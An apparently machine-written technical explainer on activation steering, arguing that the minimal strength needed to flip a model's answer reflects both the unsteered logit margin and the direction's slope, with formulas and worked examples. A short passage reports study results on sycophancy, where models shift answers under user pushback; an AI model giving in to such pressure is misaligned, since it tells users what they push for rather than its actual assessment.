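# How baseline answer confidence affects claims about minimal steering strength

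## What a minimal steering strength is and what it is taken to show

Activation steering changes what a language model outputs without retraining it. While the model processes a prompt, researchers add a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes to get from the prompt to the next word. The vector, called a steering direction, represents a concept or an answer, and the steering strength, α, sets how far the activations move along it. Engineers use steering to control models, for instance to make one refuse more requests. Researchers also use it to study them. If adding a vector for refusal makes a model refuse, the vector has some causal effect on refusal. One way to measure that effect is to find the smallest strength at which the answer changes.

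In an invented example, a model answers "yes" to two yes/no questions, and a researcher steers it towards "no" along the same direction each time. The first answer flips at a strength of 0.8 and the second at 12. The direction may matter fifteen times more to the first answer, or the model may have barely preferred "yes" on the first question, so that a little steering was enough. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two strengths alone.

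### Activations, logits and steering directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Llama 3.1 8B, one of four models steered in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. The activation at a chosen layer, written h, is the value of the residual stream at that layer.

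After the last layer the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For a yes/no question only two logits decide which answer wins, and Raj accordingly computes the softmax over the two offered answers alone. The probability of the original answer then depends only on the margin m, its logit minus the logit of the target answer:

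p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The margin is also the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A margin of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 for the original answer, or a probability of 95%, while a margin of 0.2 means a probability of 55%. A model that always outputs the more likely answer outputs "yes" in both cases. Steering towards "no" is meant to lower the margin to zero, where the two answers tie and the output flips.

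A steering direction is usually computed as a difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate this with code safety. They run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract the second average from the first to get the vector v. To steer on a new prompt, they replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv and let the remaining layers run as usual. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The method leaves several choices open, including the layer, the examples in the second set, and whether to add v at every prompt token or only the last.

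There are other ways to find a steering direction. In sixteen models, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) takes the direction from a logistic regression that predicts the model's own yes/no answers from its activations. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, take theirs from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. The addition step is the same in all of these methods.

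### Measuring a raw threshold

The raw threshold, α*, is the smallest steering strength at which the answer changes to the target. To measure it for one question, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Fix the question, the two answers, the layer, the token positions and the decoding rule. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, so that any difference between outputs comes from α.
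2. Run the model at α = 0 and record the answer. If it already equals the target, there is no flip to measure.
3. Raise α, either over a fixed grid of values or by bisection.
4. At each strength, check that the output is still coherent.
5. Record the lowest strength at which a coherent output gives the target answer.

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, follow roughly this procedure for each prompt, using a second language model to judge the responses. One of their harmless prompts asks what an execution is. Without steering, the model Tülu-3-8B explains the term. With a refusal vector added at a dose of 3, it declines to help, which is recorded as the flip. At a dose of 7, it repeats the same apology over and over.

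The precision of a measured minimal strength depends on the spacing of the strengths tested. Khan and colleagues test strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, and in one of their conditions 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at 2, 3 or 5. On that grid, a recorded threshold of 5 can mean anything above 3 and up to 5. Bisection is more precise for the same effort. The algorithm in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) starts with the interval from 0 to 10, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain the target value, and stops once the interval is narrower than 0.01, which takes ten halvings. It searches for a strength that gives a certain level of coherence, but the same method finds the strength at which the answer flips, provided the answer changes only once within the interval.

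The coherence check matters because enough steering will break any model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the logits of a standard transformer approach values that depend on the steering vector and not on the prompt. A "no" produced near that limit is not evidence about the question. Coherence can degrade well before that limit. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that coherence fell sharply over coefficients from 1 to 20, while the trait its vectors were meant to produce peaked at low to moderate strength. Khan and colleagues discard an output if it has fewer than five tokens, if one token repeats more than 15 times in a row, or if the unsteered model assigns the text a very low probability. At one layer, these filters removed about 24% of their outputs. If the answer never flips cleanly at any usable strength, the researcher has only a lower bound on the minimal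 strength, called a censored threshold.

Studies define the threshold differently, so their numbers are hard to compare. Khan and colleagues define it as the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate over 100 prompts by ten percentage points. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steer with vectors unrelated to the question and set each vector's strength so that the average quality of the first attempt at an answer falls to 30 out of 100. Both thresholds are calculated over many answers, so neither gives the strength at which a single answer flips.

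Some experiments count how many answers flip at one fixed strength instead of searching for the minimal strength. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a model's answer could follow either of two documents, and in 103 of 200 cases it followed the second. Steering at a strength of 3 along a source-choice direction moved 41 answers from the first document to the second and one the other way, while a matched random direction barely changed how often the model followed the second. The same strength thus flipped fewer than half of the 97 answers that had followed the first document, so the minimal strength for one direction can evidently differ a good deal between items.

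### Units of steering strength

A strength of 0.8 has no meaning until one knows what α multiplies. Three conventions are common.

The steering strength α can be a multiple of the raw vector, so that α = 1 adds the whole difference between the two means. It can also be an absolute step length in activation space, if the researcher first scales the vector to length one. Or it can be a fraction of the activation's norm (its length). *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this last unit and sweeps it from 0 to 1, because activation norms vary so much with depth and between model families that one fixed step could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

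Thresholds given as multiples of the raw vector are the easiest to misread. If one vector is twice as long as another, half the coefficient produces the same step, so the longer vector appears to need less steering to flip an answer even when its direction is no better. Bodin and colleagues report thresholds both as step lengths and as multiples of the raw vector. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, two of their refusal vectors for Tülu-3-8B flipped the median prompt at the same step length. The vectors had lengths of 5.918 and 2.829, so their thresholds as multiples of the raw vector were 0.689 and 1.442, which makes the longer vector look about twice as effective.

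A steering vector's length carries some information about the examples used to build it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that the differences between paired examples are about equally long in every dataset, but partly cancel when averaged if they point in different directions. A long mean difference is therefore a sign that the examples agree. The length is worth reporting separately, but it should not be the unit in which the threshold is measured.

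The discrepancies are larger between models and methods. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) sweeps coefficients up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, because Qwen's activations are smaller. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) uses a coefficient of 1 for difference-of-means vectors and, for most models, 20 for vectors built in other ways. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that larger Qwen3 models looked steadily easier to steer when they used raw coefficients and a fixed layer. But adding the raw vector once displaced the activations by 12% to 27% of their norm, depending on the model. The trend depended on the combination of units, measure of effect, and choice of layer and strength, and it disappeared when the researchers corrected any one of these.

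Relative units need a stated reference as well. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activation norms ranged from about 244 to 391, and the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. Defining α = 1 as one activation norm would have made the step roughly seven times larger than defining it as one vector length. Raj handles this by reporting both the coefficient applied and the resulting step as a share of the typical activation norm. The absolute step length is enough for comparing directions at a single layer of a single model. Below, α means step length unless another unit is given.

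None of this explains the difference between the two opening questions. The vector and layer were the same for both, so flipping the second answer did take a step fifteen times as long as flipping the first.

### From a low threshold to an important representation

When researchers treat a low threshold as evidence about how a model works, the argument usually has this shape:

1. The threshold is low, so the direction acts strongly on the answer.
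2. The direction acts strongly on the answer, so the representation it stands for is important to how the model answers.

This argument has two inferences: that a low threshold means the direction is strong, and that a strong direction means the representation is important. The second inference has its own problems. Wu and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that a model may not use a variable that can be read from its activations. A strong effect from steering along a direction also does not by itself prove that the model relies on that direction when it is not being steered.

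Baseline confidence enters at the first step. A threshold measures how far the activations had to move before the answer changed, and that distance depends on where the answer started as well as on how fast the direction moved it. ("Why the threshold depends on both the starting margin and the direction" gives the formula.)

How much this matters depends on what is being compared. Khan and colleagues define steerability as the minimum coefficient and describe features with low values as more responsive. Within one model that is largely fair, since every feature faces the same 100 prompts with the same unsteered answers. It is shakier when they compare models. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma-2 model only 2 of 75 features failed to reach the threshold, against 12 of 100 at layer 20 of the smaller one, and they suggest that refusal features in the larger model respond more readily. The larger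 model may also have started closer to refusing on some of those prompts. (Layer 20 is also about halfway through the larger model and three quarters of the way through the smaller, which is a further difference.)

Bodin and colleagues report a real case similar to the opening pair. They used a single vector to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards refusing harmless requests. The median of the lowest strengths that turned an answer into a refusal was 2 on OR-Bench, whose prompts resemble harmful requests, and 6 on Alpaca, which has ordinary requests such as asking for a recipe. Before any steering, the model already refused 32% of the OR-Bench prompts and none of the Alpaca prompts. It seems likely that many of the OR-Bench prompts it did answer were already close to being refused, and that this explains at least part of the gap. The refusal labels can't confirm this because they record only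 whether the model refused, not how close it was to doing the opposite.

The invented example omits the unsteered margins for the two questions. If they were 0.2 logits for the first question and 3 for the second, the direction removed 0.2 logits over a step of 0.8 and 3 logits over a step of 12. That is 0.25 logits per unit of strength in both cases, so the fifteenfold gap comes entirely from the starting margins. If both margins were instead 3 logits, the direction reduced the first margin fifteen times as fast as the second. The run at α = 0 already computes these margins, so a researcher who saves the logits along with the answer can tell the two cases apart.

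## Why the threshold depends on both the starting margin and the direction

Suppose that each unit of steering removes the same number of logits from the margin. The margin is then a straight line in the steering strength:

m(α) = m0 − sα

Here m0 is the unsteered margin and s is the slope, the number of logits lost per unit of strength. The answer flips where the line reaches zero, which gives the raw threshold:

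α* = m0 / s

A low threshold can come from a small starting margin or a steep slope s. If s is zero or negative, steering never closes the margin, so there is no threshold.

If the slope is 0.5 for both questions in the opening pair, thresholds of 0.8 and 12 require margins of 0.4 and 6, so the model gave "yes" a probability of about 0.60 on the first question and 0.998 on the second. Earlier, margins of 0.2 and 3 with a slope of 0.25 gave the same thresholds. The threshold depends only on the ratio of margin to slope, so measuring the threshold more precisely won't help recover the margin.

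At a given slope, the threshold is proportional to the answer's margin in logits, and answers with similar probabilities can have very different margins. An answer with a probability of 99% has a margin of 4.6, and one with 99.99% has a margin of 9.2, so the second takes twice as much steering to change. Near a tie, probabilities of 50.25% and 52.5% correspond to margins of 0.01 and 0.1, so the second threshold is ten times the first.

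### Splitting the spread of thresholds

Across a set of questions, both the margin and the slope will vary. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

log α* = log m0 − log s

The variance of the log thresholds then has three parts:

Var(log α*) = Var(log m0) + Var(log s) − 2 Cov(log m0, log s)

The covariance is positive when confident items also have steep slopes. The two effects then partly offset each other, so thresholds vary less. If the slope is proportional to the margin, every item has the same threshold regardless of its confidence. When the covariance is negative, confident items also move less per unit of steering, which spreads the thresholds further apart.

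One way to assign shares is to split the covariance term equally, so the margin's part is Var(log m0) − Cov and the slope's part is Var(log s) − Cov. The following illustration uses invented values, with standard deviations of 1 for log m0 and 0.5 for log s.

| Correlation between log m0 and log s | Var(log α*) | Margin's share | Slope's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 100% | 0% |
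| −0.5 | 1.75 | 71% | 29% |

The slope variance is the same in all three rows, but its share falls to zero when the correlation is +0.5, so it's better to report the two variances and the covariance than the shares alone.

The split covers only items that flipped, because the others have no measured threshold. It is also sensitive to near-ties, because the logarithm of a margin falls without limit as the margin approaches zero. A few near-ties can therefore account for most of the variance.

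### A model in which the formula is exact

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse steering in a simplified language model where the logits change exactly linearly with steering strength. The logits are a fixed matrix times the activation, with no further layers or normalization in between, so adding αv to the activation adds α times a fixed vector to the logits. They also assume that the model has perfectly learned the next-token probabilities of its training data.

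Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Each token has its own M, which is its average log-probability over the contexts that express the concept minus its average over the contrast contexts.

The threshold between an original answer a and a target answer b follows in a few steps. Dividing one steered probability by the other removes the rescaling, because it affects both equally:

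p_α(a) / p_α(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp(−α(M_b − M_a))

The logarithm of the left side is the margin at strength α, and the logarithm of p(a)/p(b) is the unsteered margin:

m(α) = m0 − α(M_b − M_a)

So the slope is M_b − M_a, and the two answers tie at α* = m0 / (M_b − M_a). This strength multiplies the raw vector v, so the step length is α* times the length of v.

Suppose the target token is on average three times as likely in contexts that express the concept as in the contrasting ones, and the original token is half as likely. Each unit of α then multiplies the odds of the target over the original by six. An original answer that starts with 2 to 1 odds over the target flips at a strength of 0.39, and one that starts at 20 to 1 flips at 1.67.

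The slope in this model depends on the vector and the two tokens but not on the prompt. If a researcher asks many questions with the same two answers and steers along one vector, the thresholds differ only because the starting margins differ. In this setting, M is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for all others, so steering from a token outside the concept to one inside it always works, given enough strength.

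The formula gives the strength at which b overtakes a, but the model may not output b at that strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as strength increases, most tokens gain probability up to some point and then lose it to the few tokens with the highest M. A third token may therefore become the most likely before b does, or soon after. Comparing only the two offered answers avoids this problem.

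Real transformers depart from the model in two ways. They normalize the final activation before computing logits, which weakens the effect of the added vector as it grows, and the layers after the steered one may not respond in proportion to α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the predicted shapes of the probability and loss curves on eleven language models, but they did not test whether the margin between two answers falls linearly with α.

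### A test on real models

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) treat a model as assigning a degree of belief to a concept and assume that it represents the concept along a single direction in its activations. From this they derive that steering shifts the log-odds of the concept by a constant amount per unit of strength.

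Their main experiments use five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each set belongs to a persona, such as psychopathy or narcissism, which the models normally don't adopt. The persona would answer "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, so a general preference for "yes" can't produce the result. Before each question, the researchers place between 0 and 128 examples answered as the persona would. They also add a difference-of-means vector at one layer, with strengths from −10 to 10. They then measure the probability of the answer that fits the persona.

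Their equation for the log-odds of that answer, after N examples and at steering strength α, is:

log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−κ)

The researchers fit the four constants a, b, γ and κ to the data. The margin of the model's ordinary answer is the same expression with the sign reversed. So a is the slope, and −(b + γN^(1−κ)) is the unsteered margin after N examples. Setting the log-odds to zero gives:

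α* = −(b + γN^(1−κ)) / a

In this equation, the examples reduce the starting margin and leave the slope unchanged. If a researcher measured the threshold with an empty prompt and then with ten persona examples, the vector would look more powerful the second time, even though its effect per unit was the same.

The fitted equation predicted the probabilities at held-out strengths with an average correlation over the five personas of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B. It also predicted the number of examples at which the persona's answer overtakes the ordinary one, with correlations of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 in the three smaller models. The second result is more directly relevant to thresholds because the log-odds cross zero at that point.

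In Llama-3.1-8B, the straight line held only for strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At much larger strengths the probability drifted back towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, and usually worked in only one or a few layers of the models that did respond. So s depends on the model and the layer as well as the concept.

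The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for α* = m0/s on single questions than it might seem. The researchers held out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, so most predictions interpolated between strengths used in the fit. Much of the variation also came from the number of examples. Each data point was an average over 100 sampled prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues note that the equation fits averages better than raw data.

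A slope read from a curve averaged over questions is also likely to be too shallow. For example, if two questions have margins of 1 and 5 and each has a slope of 1, then at a strength of 3 their original answers have probabilities of 12% and 88%, which average to 50%. Around that point, the log-odds of the average fall by only 0.42 per unit of strength, less than half the slope for either question. We would expect an S-shaped average curve if individual questions follow straight lines in log-odds, but seeing one doesn't establish that they do.

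### Distance to the decision boundary

Geometrically, the decision boundary is the set of activations at which the two answers tie. This boundary is almost flat near the end of the network, where the logits are approximately linear in the activation.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, work out the final-layer case. Each token has a row of weights in the matrix that produces the logits. Let d be the target answer's row minus the original answer's row, and let ‖d‖ be its length. They prove that a step of length ε can reduce the margin by at most ε‖d‖, and that the best step points along d. The shortest step that flips the answer therefore has length m0/‖d‖, where m0 is the starting margin.

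Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, used this distance long before activation steering did. DeepFool, a 2016 algorithm, computes the distance from an input to a linear boundary as the classifier's score divided by the length of the score's gradient. If the boundary is curved, DeepFool moves the input to the estimated boundary and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes.

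A steering direction that represents a concept will rarely point straight at the boundary. If the angle between the direction and d is φ, the slope is s = ‖d‖ cos φ, and the threshold becomes:

α* = m0 / (‖d‖ cos φ)

If, again for illustration, the margin is 6 and d has length 2, the shortest possible step is 3. A direction at 60 degrees to d needs a step of 6, and one at 80 degrees needs about 17. Only the angle depends on the concept, because the margin and the length of d are the same for every direction tested on that question.

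Because the threshold depends on direction, a matched random direction is a useful control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64. A step in a random direction would therefore have to be around 64 times longer than the shortest step that changes the answer, and half of all random directions would push the margin the wrong way.

In earlier layers, the gradient of the margin replaces d. It varies from prompt to prompt and is accurate only for small steps. Khorasani and colleagues use it to build an intervention that recomputes the best direction for each prompt. Such a method flips answers efficiently, but its thresholds mostly measure how far each prompt lies from the boundary and carry little information about any particular concept.

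### Why the slope concerns two logits

Whether an answer flips depends on the difference between two logits, and steering usually changes both, so the rise in the target answer's logit isn't enough to measure a direction's strength. Suppose one direction raises "no" by 2 logits per unit and "yes" by 1.5, while another raises "no" by 1 and lowers "yes" by 1. The first raises "no" twice as fast, but it narrows the margin between "yes" and "no" by only 0.5 logits per unit, compared with 2 for the second. It therefore needs four times as much steering to flip the same answer from "yes" to "no".

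Khorasani and colleagues prove that along the step that raises the target logit fastest, the margin closes at ‖d‖ cos θ per unit, where θ is the angle between d and the target token's weights. When that angle exceeds 90 degrees, the step raises the original answer's logit by more than the target's, so the margin widens. This can happen when the two tokens have similar weights. For example, "is" and "are" both fit after "The key", and a step that raises the logit of one may well raise the other's too.

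When probabilities are measured over the whole vocabulary, steering can make "no" ten times as probable by taking probability from unrelated tokens, without narrowing the margin between "no" and "yes".

### What any flip implies about the starting margin

The straight line is an approximation, but Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a bound that requires no assumption about the classifier. They study image classifiers and mild changes to the picture, such as a slight rotation or added noise. Their proof uses only the logits before and after the change, so it also holds when the change is a steering vector.

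The argument runs as follows:

1. For the target to overtake the original answer, the change in the target's logit minus the change in the original's logit must be at least m0.
2. This difference can't exceed the sum of the two changes, ignoring their signs.
3. That sum can't exceed √2 times the length of the full vector of logit changes, written Δ.

So whenever an answer flips:

m0 ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

If the vector of logit changes, Δ, has length 3 when the answer flips, the original margin was at most about 4.2. An answer that flips when its logits have barely moved must therefore have started close to a tie. But a large Δ need not cause a flip. Raising every logit by 10, for example, would make Δ very long without changing any margin.

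Kalita and Singh use the bound to predict from the margin alone which answers will stay the same. To apply their method to steering, one would fix a strength, record √2‖Δ‖ on a calibration set of prompts, and take roughly the 95th percentile of those values. For a new prompt of the same kind, the chance that its margin exceeds this value and its answer still flips is at most 5%. The guarantee held in all 84 runs on their image classifiers. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers or steering the model on the new prompt, but it can fail if the new prompts differ in kind from the calibration set.

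They also tested whether the size of the logit changes helps detect mistakes once the margin is known. Among images with similar margins, this size separated wrong predictions from right ones with a score of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The result concerns errors in image classification rather than the importance of a representation, but here too a test based on flips seemed to measure something new and mostly repeated the information in the margin.

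The formula itself survives in a weaker form when the margin doesn't fall in a straight line. Between a strength of zero and the flip, the margin drops from m0 to zero, so m0/α* is always the average loss per unit over that stretch. A curved margin does prevent a researcher from measuring the slope at one small strength and predicting the threshold from it. ("When steering has a curved, reversed or missing effect" covers such cases.)

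### Which comparisons share a starting margin

When a researcher compares two thresholds, the margins matter only if they differ. For thresholds A and B, the ratio is:

α*_A / α*_B = (m0_A / m0_B) × (s_B / s_A)

If both thresholds come from the same question with the same target answer, the margins are equal and the ratio of the thresholds depends only on the slopes. The common comparisons therefore fall into the following groups.

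| Comparison | Does m0 cancel? | What else can cause a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions, same questions and target answers | Yes | Nothing on the margin side |
| One direction, two sets of questions | No | One set may contain more near-ties |
| Two concepts, each with its own questions | No | The model may be surer about one topic |
| Two models, same questions | No | Confidence and activation scale both differ |
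| One model before and after training | No | Training may change confidence, slope or both |

The first row applies only under certain conditions. On the same multiple-choice question, a direction towards option B and one towards option C usually have different starting margins (m0), because the model rarely ranks the two options equally. Comparing layers within one model doesn't change the starting margin, since the unsteered run is identical, but the choice of units still matters.

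Averaging thresholds across questions can also make the comparison between directions depend on the margins again. For example, suppose direction A has a slope of 1 on two questions with margins 0.4 and 6, while direction B has a slope of 2 on the uncertain question and 0.5 on the confident one. A's thresholds are 0.4 and 6, with a mean of 3.2, and B's are 0.2 and 12, with a mean of 6.1. B looks about half as effective as A, even though it is twice as effective on one question and half as effective on the other, because the confident question has most of the weight in the arithmetic mean. The averages of the log thresholds are equal for the two directions, as they should be when the two differences offset each other.

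Comparing thresholds before and after training can mislead whether or not the threshold changes. If training raises the margin from 2 to 6 and leaves the slope at 0.5, the threshold rises from 4 to 12. Someone might conclude that the direction has lost two thirds of its influence, even though it moves the margin as fast as before. If training instead doubles every logit, the margin and slope both double, so the threshold stays the same even though the model is more confident and the direction moves the margin twice as fast.

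### Many features on one set of prompts

Khan and colleagues made both kinds of comparison. They wanted to know whether one can predict, before running the model, how much steering a feature will need. They selected features that were more active on harmful prompts than on neutral text, and kept those that measurably changed the model's output. For each feature, they measured the threshold for a ten-point rise in refusals.

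The main predictor was how crowded a feature's direction is, measured as its average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest feature directions. Features in crowded regions tended to need less steering. The rank correlation between crowding and the log threshold was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and −0.288 and −0.512 at layers 20 and 22 of Gemma-2-2B. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at about −0.2, and close to zero at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the features that reached the threshold. Even where the correlation was strong, crowding helped predict the order of the features' thresholds but not their size.

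Differences in baseline confidence can't explain these correlations because, as Khan and colleagues point out, the base refusal rate is the same for every feature. They attribute the correlations to the slope. Steering along a crowded direction also pushes along its neighbours, and if those neighbours promote refusal, each unit of steering has a larger effect on refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

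When two features are compared on a set of prompts, the starting margins cancel less exactly than they do for a single question. A ten-point rise in the refusal rate over 100 prompts means about ten extra refusals, usually from the prompts nearest to refusal. If each feature has the same slope on every prompt, its threshold is the tenth-smallest margin among the answered prompts divided by that slope, so the margin cancels when the two thresholds are compared. If the features act on different prompts, their extra refusals may come from different parts of the set, and the margins may then not cancel exactly even though both features start from the same baseline.

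One of their side results illustrates the difference between counting flips and measuring margins. On Gemma-2-2B, the change in refusal rate at a strength of 1 predicted the thresholds only moderately (correlation −0.339). If each feature lowered margins linearly at its own fixed rate, the margin lost at a strength of 1 would rank the features perfectly. A refusal count doesn't reflect that loss until an answer flips, and few answers flip at low strength. The count was also noisy because their keyword classifier found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified.

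The comparisons between models have no shared baseline. The median threshold was 3 at layer 20 of both Gemma models and 5 at both layers tested in Llama-3.1-8B. Different starting margins alone could produce such a gap. For example, if two models had the same slope of 0.5 but tenth-smallest margins of 1.0 and 2.5, their thresholds would be 2 and 5. The layers, feature dictionaries and activation scale also differed between the Gemma and Llama experiments, so the gap has several possible causes.

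Matching models by refusal rate wouldn't fix this. Khan and colleagues report a baseline rate of 46% for Qwen3-8B, but another model with the same rate might answer the remaining 54 prompts with much larger or smaller margins. A model that already refused more than 90 of the 100 prompts couldn't gain ten points, so all its features would appear unsteerable regardless of their slopes.

The correlations are easier to compare across models than the thresholds. If all the features in a model share one starting margin, a larger margin multiplies every threshold by the same factor, so the ranking of features stays the same. A larger margin can still weaken the measured correlation by pushing more thresholds above the highest strength tested, or into a part of the grid where the tested strengths are further apart. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, where the correlation fell to −0.327, 46 of the 100 features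 never reached the threshold.

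## Measuring how confident the unsteered answer is

To measure the unsteered margin m0, a researcher runs the model at α = 0 and takes the difference between the two answers' logits at the position just before the answer. Log-probabilities work equally well, because they differ from the logits by a constant that cancels in the subtraction.

Confidence has to be measured in the unsteered run. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that when text added to the prompt moved models off a correct answer, their new, wrong answers had an average probability of 0.92. A probability measured after a flip therefore reveals little about how close the original answer was to a tie.

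### Choosing the competing answer

A yes/no question has only one alternative to the unsteered answer. With more options, the researcher has to choose whether to measure that answer's margin over the steering target or over the runner-up, the second most likely answer. Suppose the logits are 6 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, and the researcher steers towards C. A's margin is 5 over the target and 1 over the runner-up. The strength at which C overtakes A depends on the margin over the target. A researcher who used the margin over the runner-up would think the answer was close to a tie and predict a strength five times too low.

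If a study counts any change of answer as a flip, it needs the margin between A and every competing answer. Steering changes each margin at its own rate, and the first competitor to overtake A sets the threshold. For example, if B starts 1 logit behind A and steering closes that gap at 0.05 logits per unit of strength, B overtakes A at a strength of 20. If C starts 5 logits behind but its gap closes at 0.5 logits per unit, C overtakes A first, at a strength of 10. The same unsteered run gives all these margins, so recording them requires no extra runs.

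When there are many options, it makes a large difference whether confidence is measured as the top answer's lead over the runner-up or over the steering target. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models given ten options put most of their probability on a few of them. A target picked at random from the ten will usually be far behind the top answer, even when the model is almost evenly split between its top two.

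In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B between answering a four-option question and abstaining, so they used the abstain option as the competitor. They built the steering vector from questions where the best answer had a high or low margin over abstaining. The best answer and the abstain option had average probabilities of 0.64 and 0.12 in the high-margin group, and 0.29 and 0.27 in the low-margin group. These averages correspond to log-odds margins of about 1.7 and 0.07.

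The researchers calibrated those probabilities by dividing every logit by a constant chosen to bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Like doubling every logit, this leaves the threshold unchanged. But a calibrated margin shouldn't be used in the same formula as an uncalibrated slope, and margins from models calibrated with different constants are no longer in the same unit.

### Pooling tokens that express one answer

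A model can express one answer with several tokens, such as "yes", "Yes" and either word with a space in front. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues counted the space-prefixed versions of their option numbers where the software returned them. To pool the tokens, add up the probabilities for each answer and then take the logarithm of the ratio:

m0 = log [ Σ p(tokens for the original answer) / Σ p(tokens for the target) ]

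The rule for pooling has to match the rule for deciding that an answer has flipped. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 30%, "yes" has 25% and "No" has 40%. The pooled margin is 0.32 in favour of yes, but greedy decoding outputs "No" because it is the most likely single token. A researcher who pools the margin should define the flip as the point where the pooled probabilities tie.

Answers with several tokens are harder to compare because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it and makes the answer look less certain. Asking for an option letter or number avoids this.

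### Removing a preference for "yes" or for option A

A model may favour the word "yes", or whichever option comes first, regardless of the question. The margin on any single prompt includes this preference as well as the model's confidence in the content.

Huang and Zhang test for it in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), where users push back on a model's verdict about a moral scenario. Their yes/no version asks either whether the action was wrong or whether it was acceptable, with the two answer words in both orders, which makes four variants. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions. They define the yes/no bias as the excess over that:

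β = P(yes | "wrong?") + P(yes | "acceptable?") − 1

In logits, the correction averages the margins for "wrong" under the two phrasings. Let c be the model's preference for the verdict "wrong" and b its preference for the word "yes". The margin is c + b under the first phrasing and c − b under the second, so the mean is c. For example, if c = 1 and b = 2, the margins are 3 and −1. The model outputs "yes" to both questions, and the averaged margin is 1.

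Averaging probabilities works less well. The same two margins correspond to probabilities of 95% and 27%, which average to 61%, a margin of only 0.45. Huang and Zhang warn that balancing cancels only part of the bias when the probability for one phrasing is 0% or 100%. Averaging the logits avoids that problem, though it assumes that the preference for "yes" adds the same number of logits to both phrasings.

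Without pushback, the bias was at most 6.6 percentage points on the moral scenarios. When pushback had a measurable effect, it usually shifted the bias towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the user claimed to be certain. Steering towards "no" might likewise change both the verdict and the preference for the word, so it makes sense to run all the variants at every strength, not only at α = 0.

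Option positions need the same treatment. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues ran GPT-4o 20 times per question with the options shuffled, its accuracy and confidence varied with the order.

An averaged margin should go with an averaged threshold. In the example above, a single run with the first phrasing starts from a margin of 3, so with a slope of 0.5 it flips at a strength of 6. Dividing the averaged margin of 1 by that threshold would give a slope of 0.17, a third of the true value. ("Adjusting a threshold for the unsteered margin" deals with measurement error in such ratios.)

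### Why agreement between samples saturates

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question many times with random sampling and count how often the answers agree. With two single-token answers and a sampling temperature of 1, the share of samples that agree estimates the answer's probability, and the log-odds of that share estimate m0. At temperature T, the log-odds estimate m0/T, so at low temperatures the share nears 100% at smaller margins. This method works acceptably for uncertain items. For example, if 14 of 21 samples agree, the estimated margin is 0.69 with a standard error of about 0.46.

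It stops working when all the samples agree. Huang and Zhang draw 21 answers to each moral scenario and note that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other answer. To get this bound, find the minority probability q at which 21 identical draws would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^21 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The log-odds at that point are ln(0.867/0.133), or about 1.9. So 21 out of 21 establishes, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the margin is above about 1.9. It could be 2 or 15. More samples raise the bound slowly, as the same calculation shows for other sample sizes:

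| Identical samples | Minority probability could be up to | Margin is at least about |
|---|---|---|
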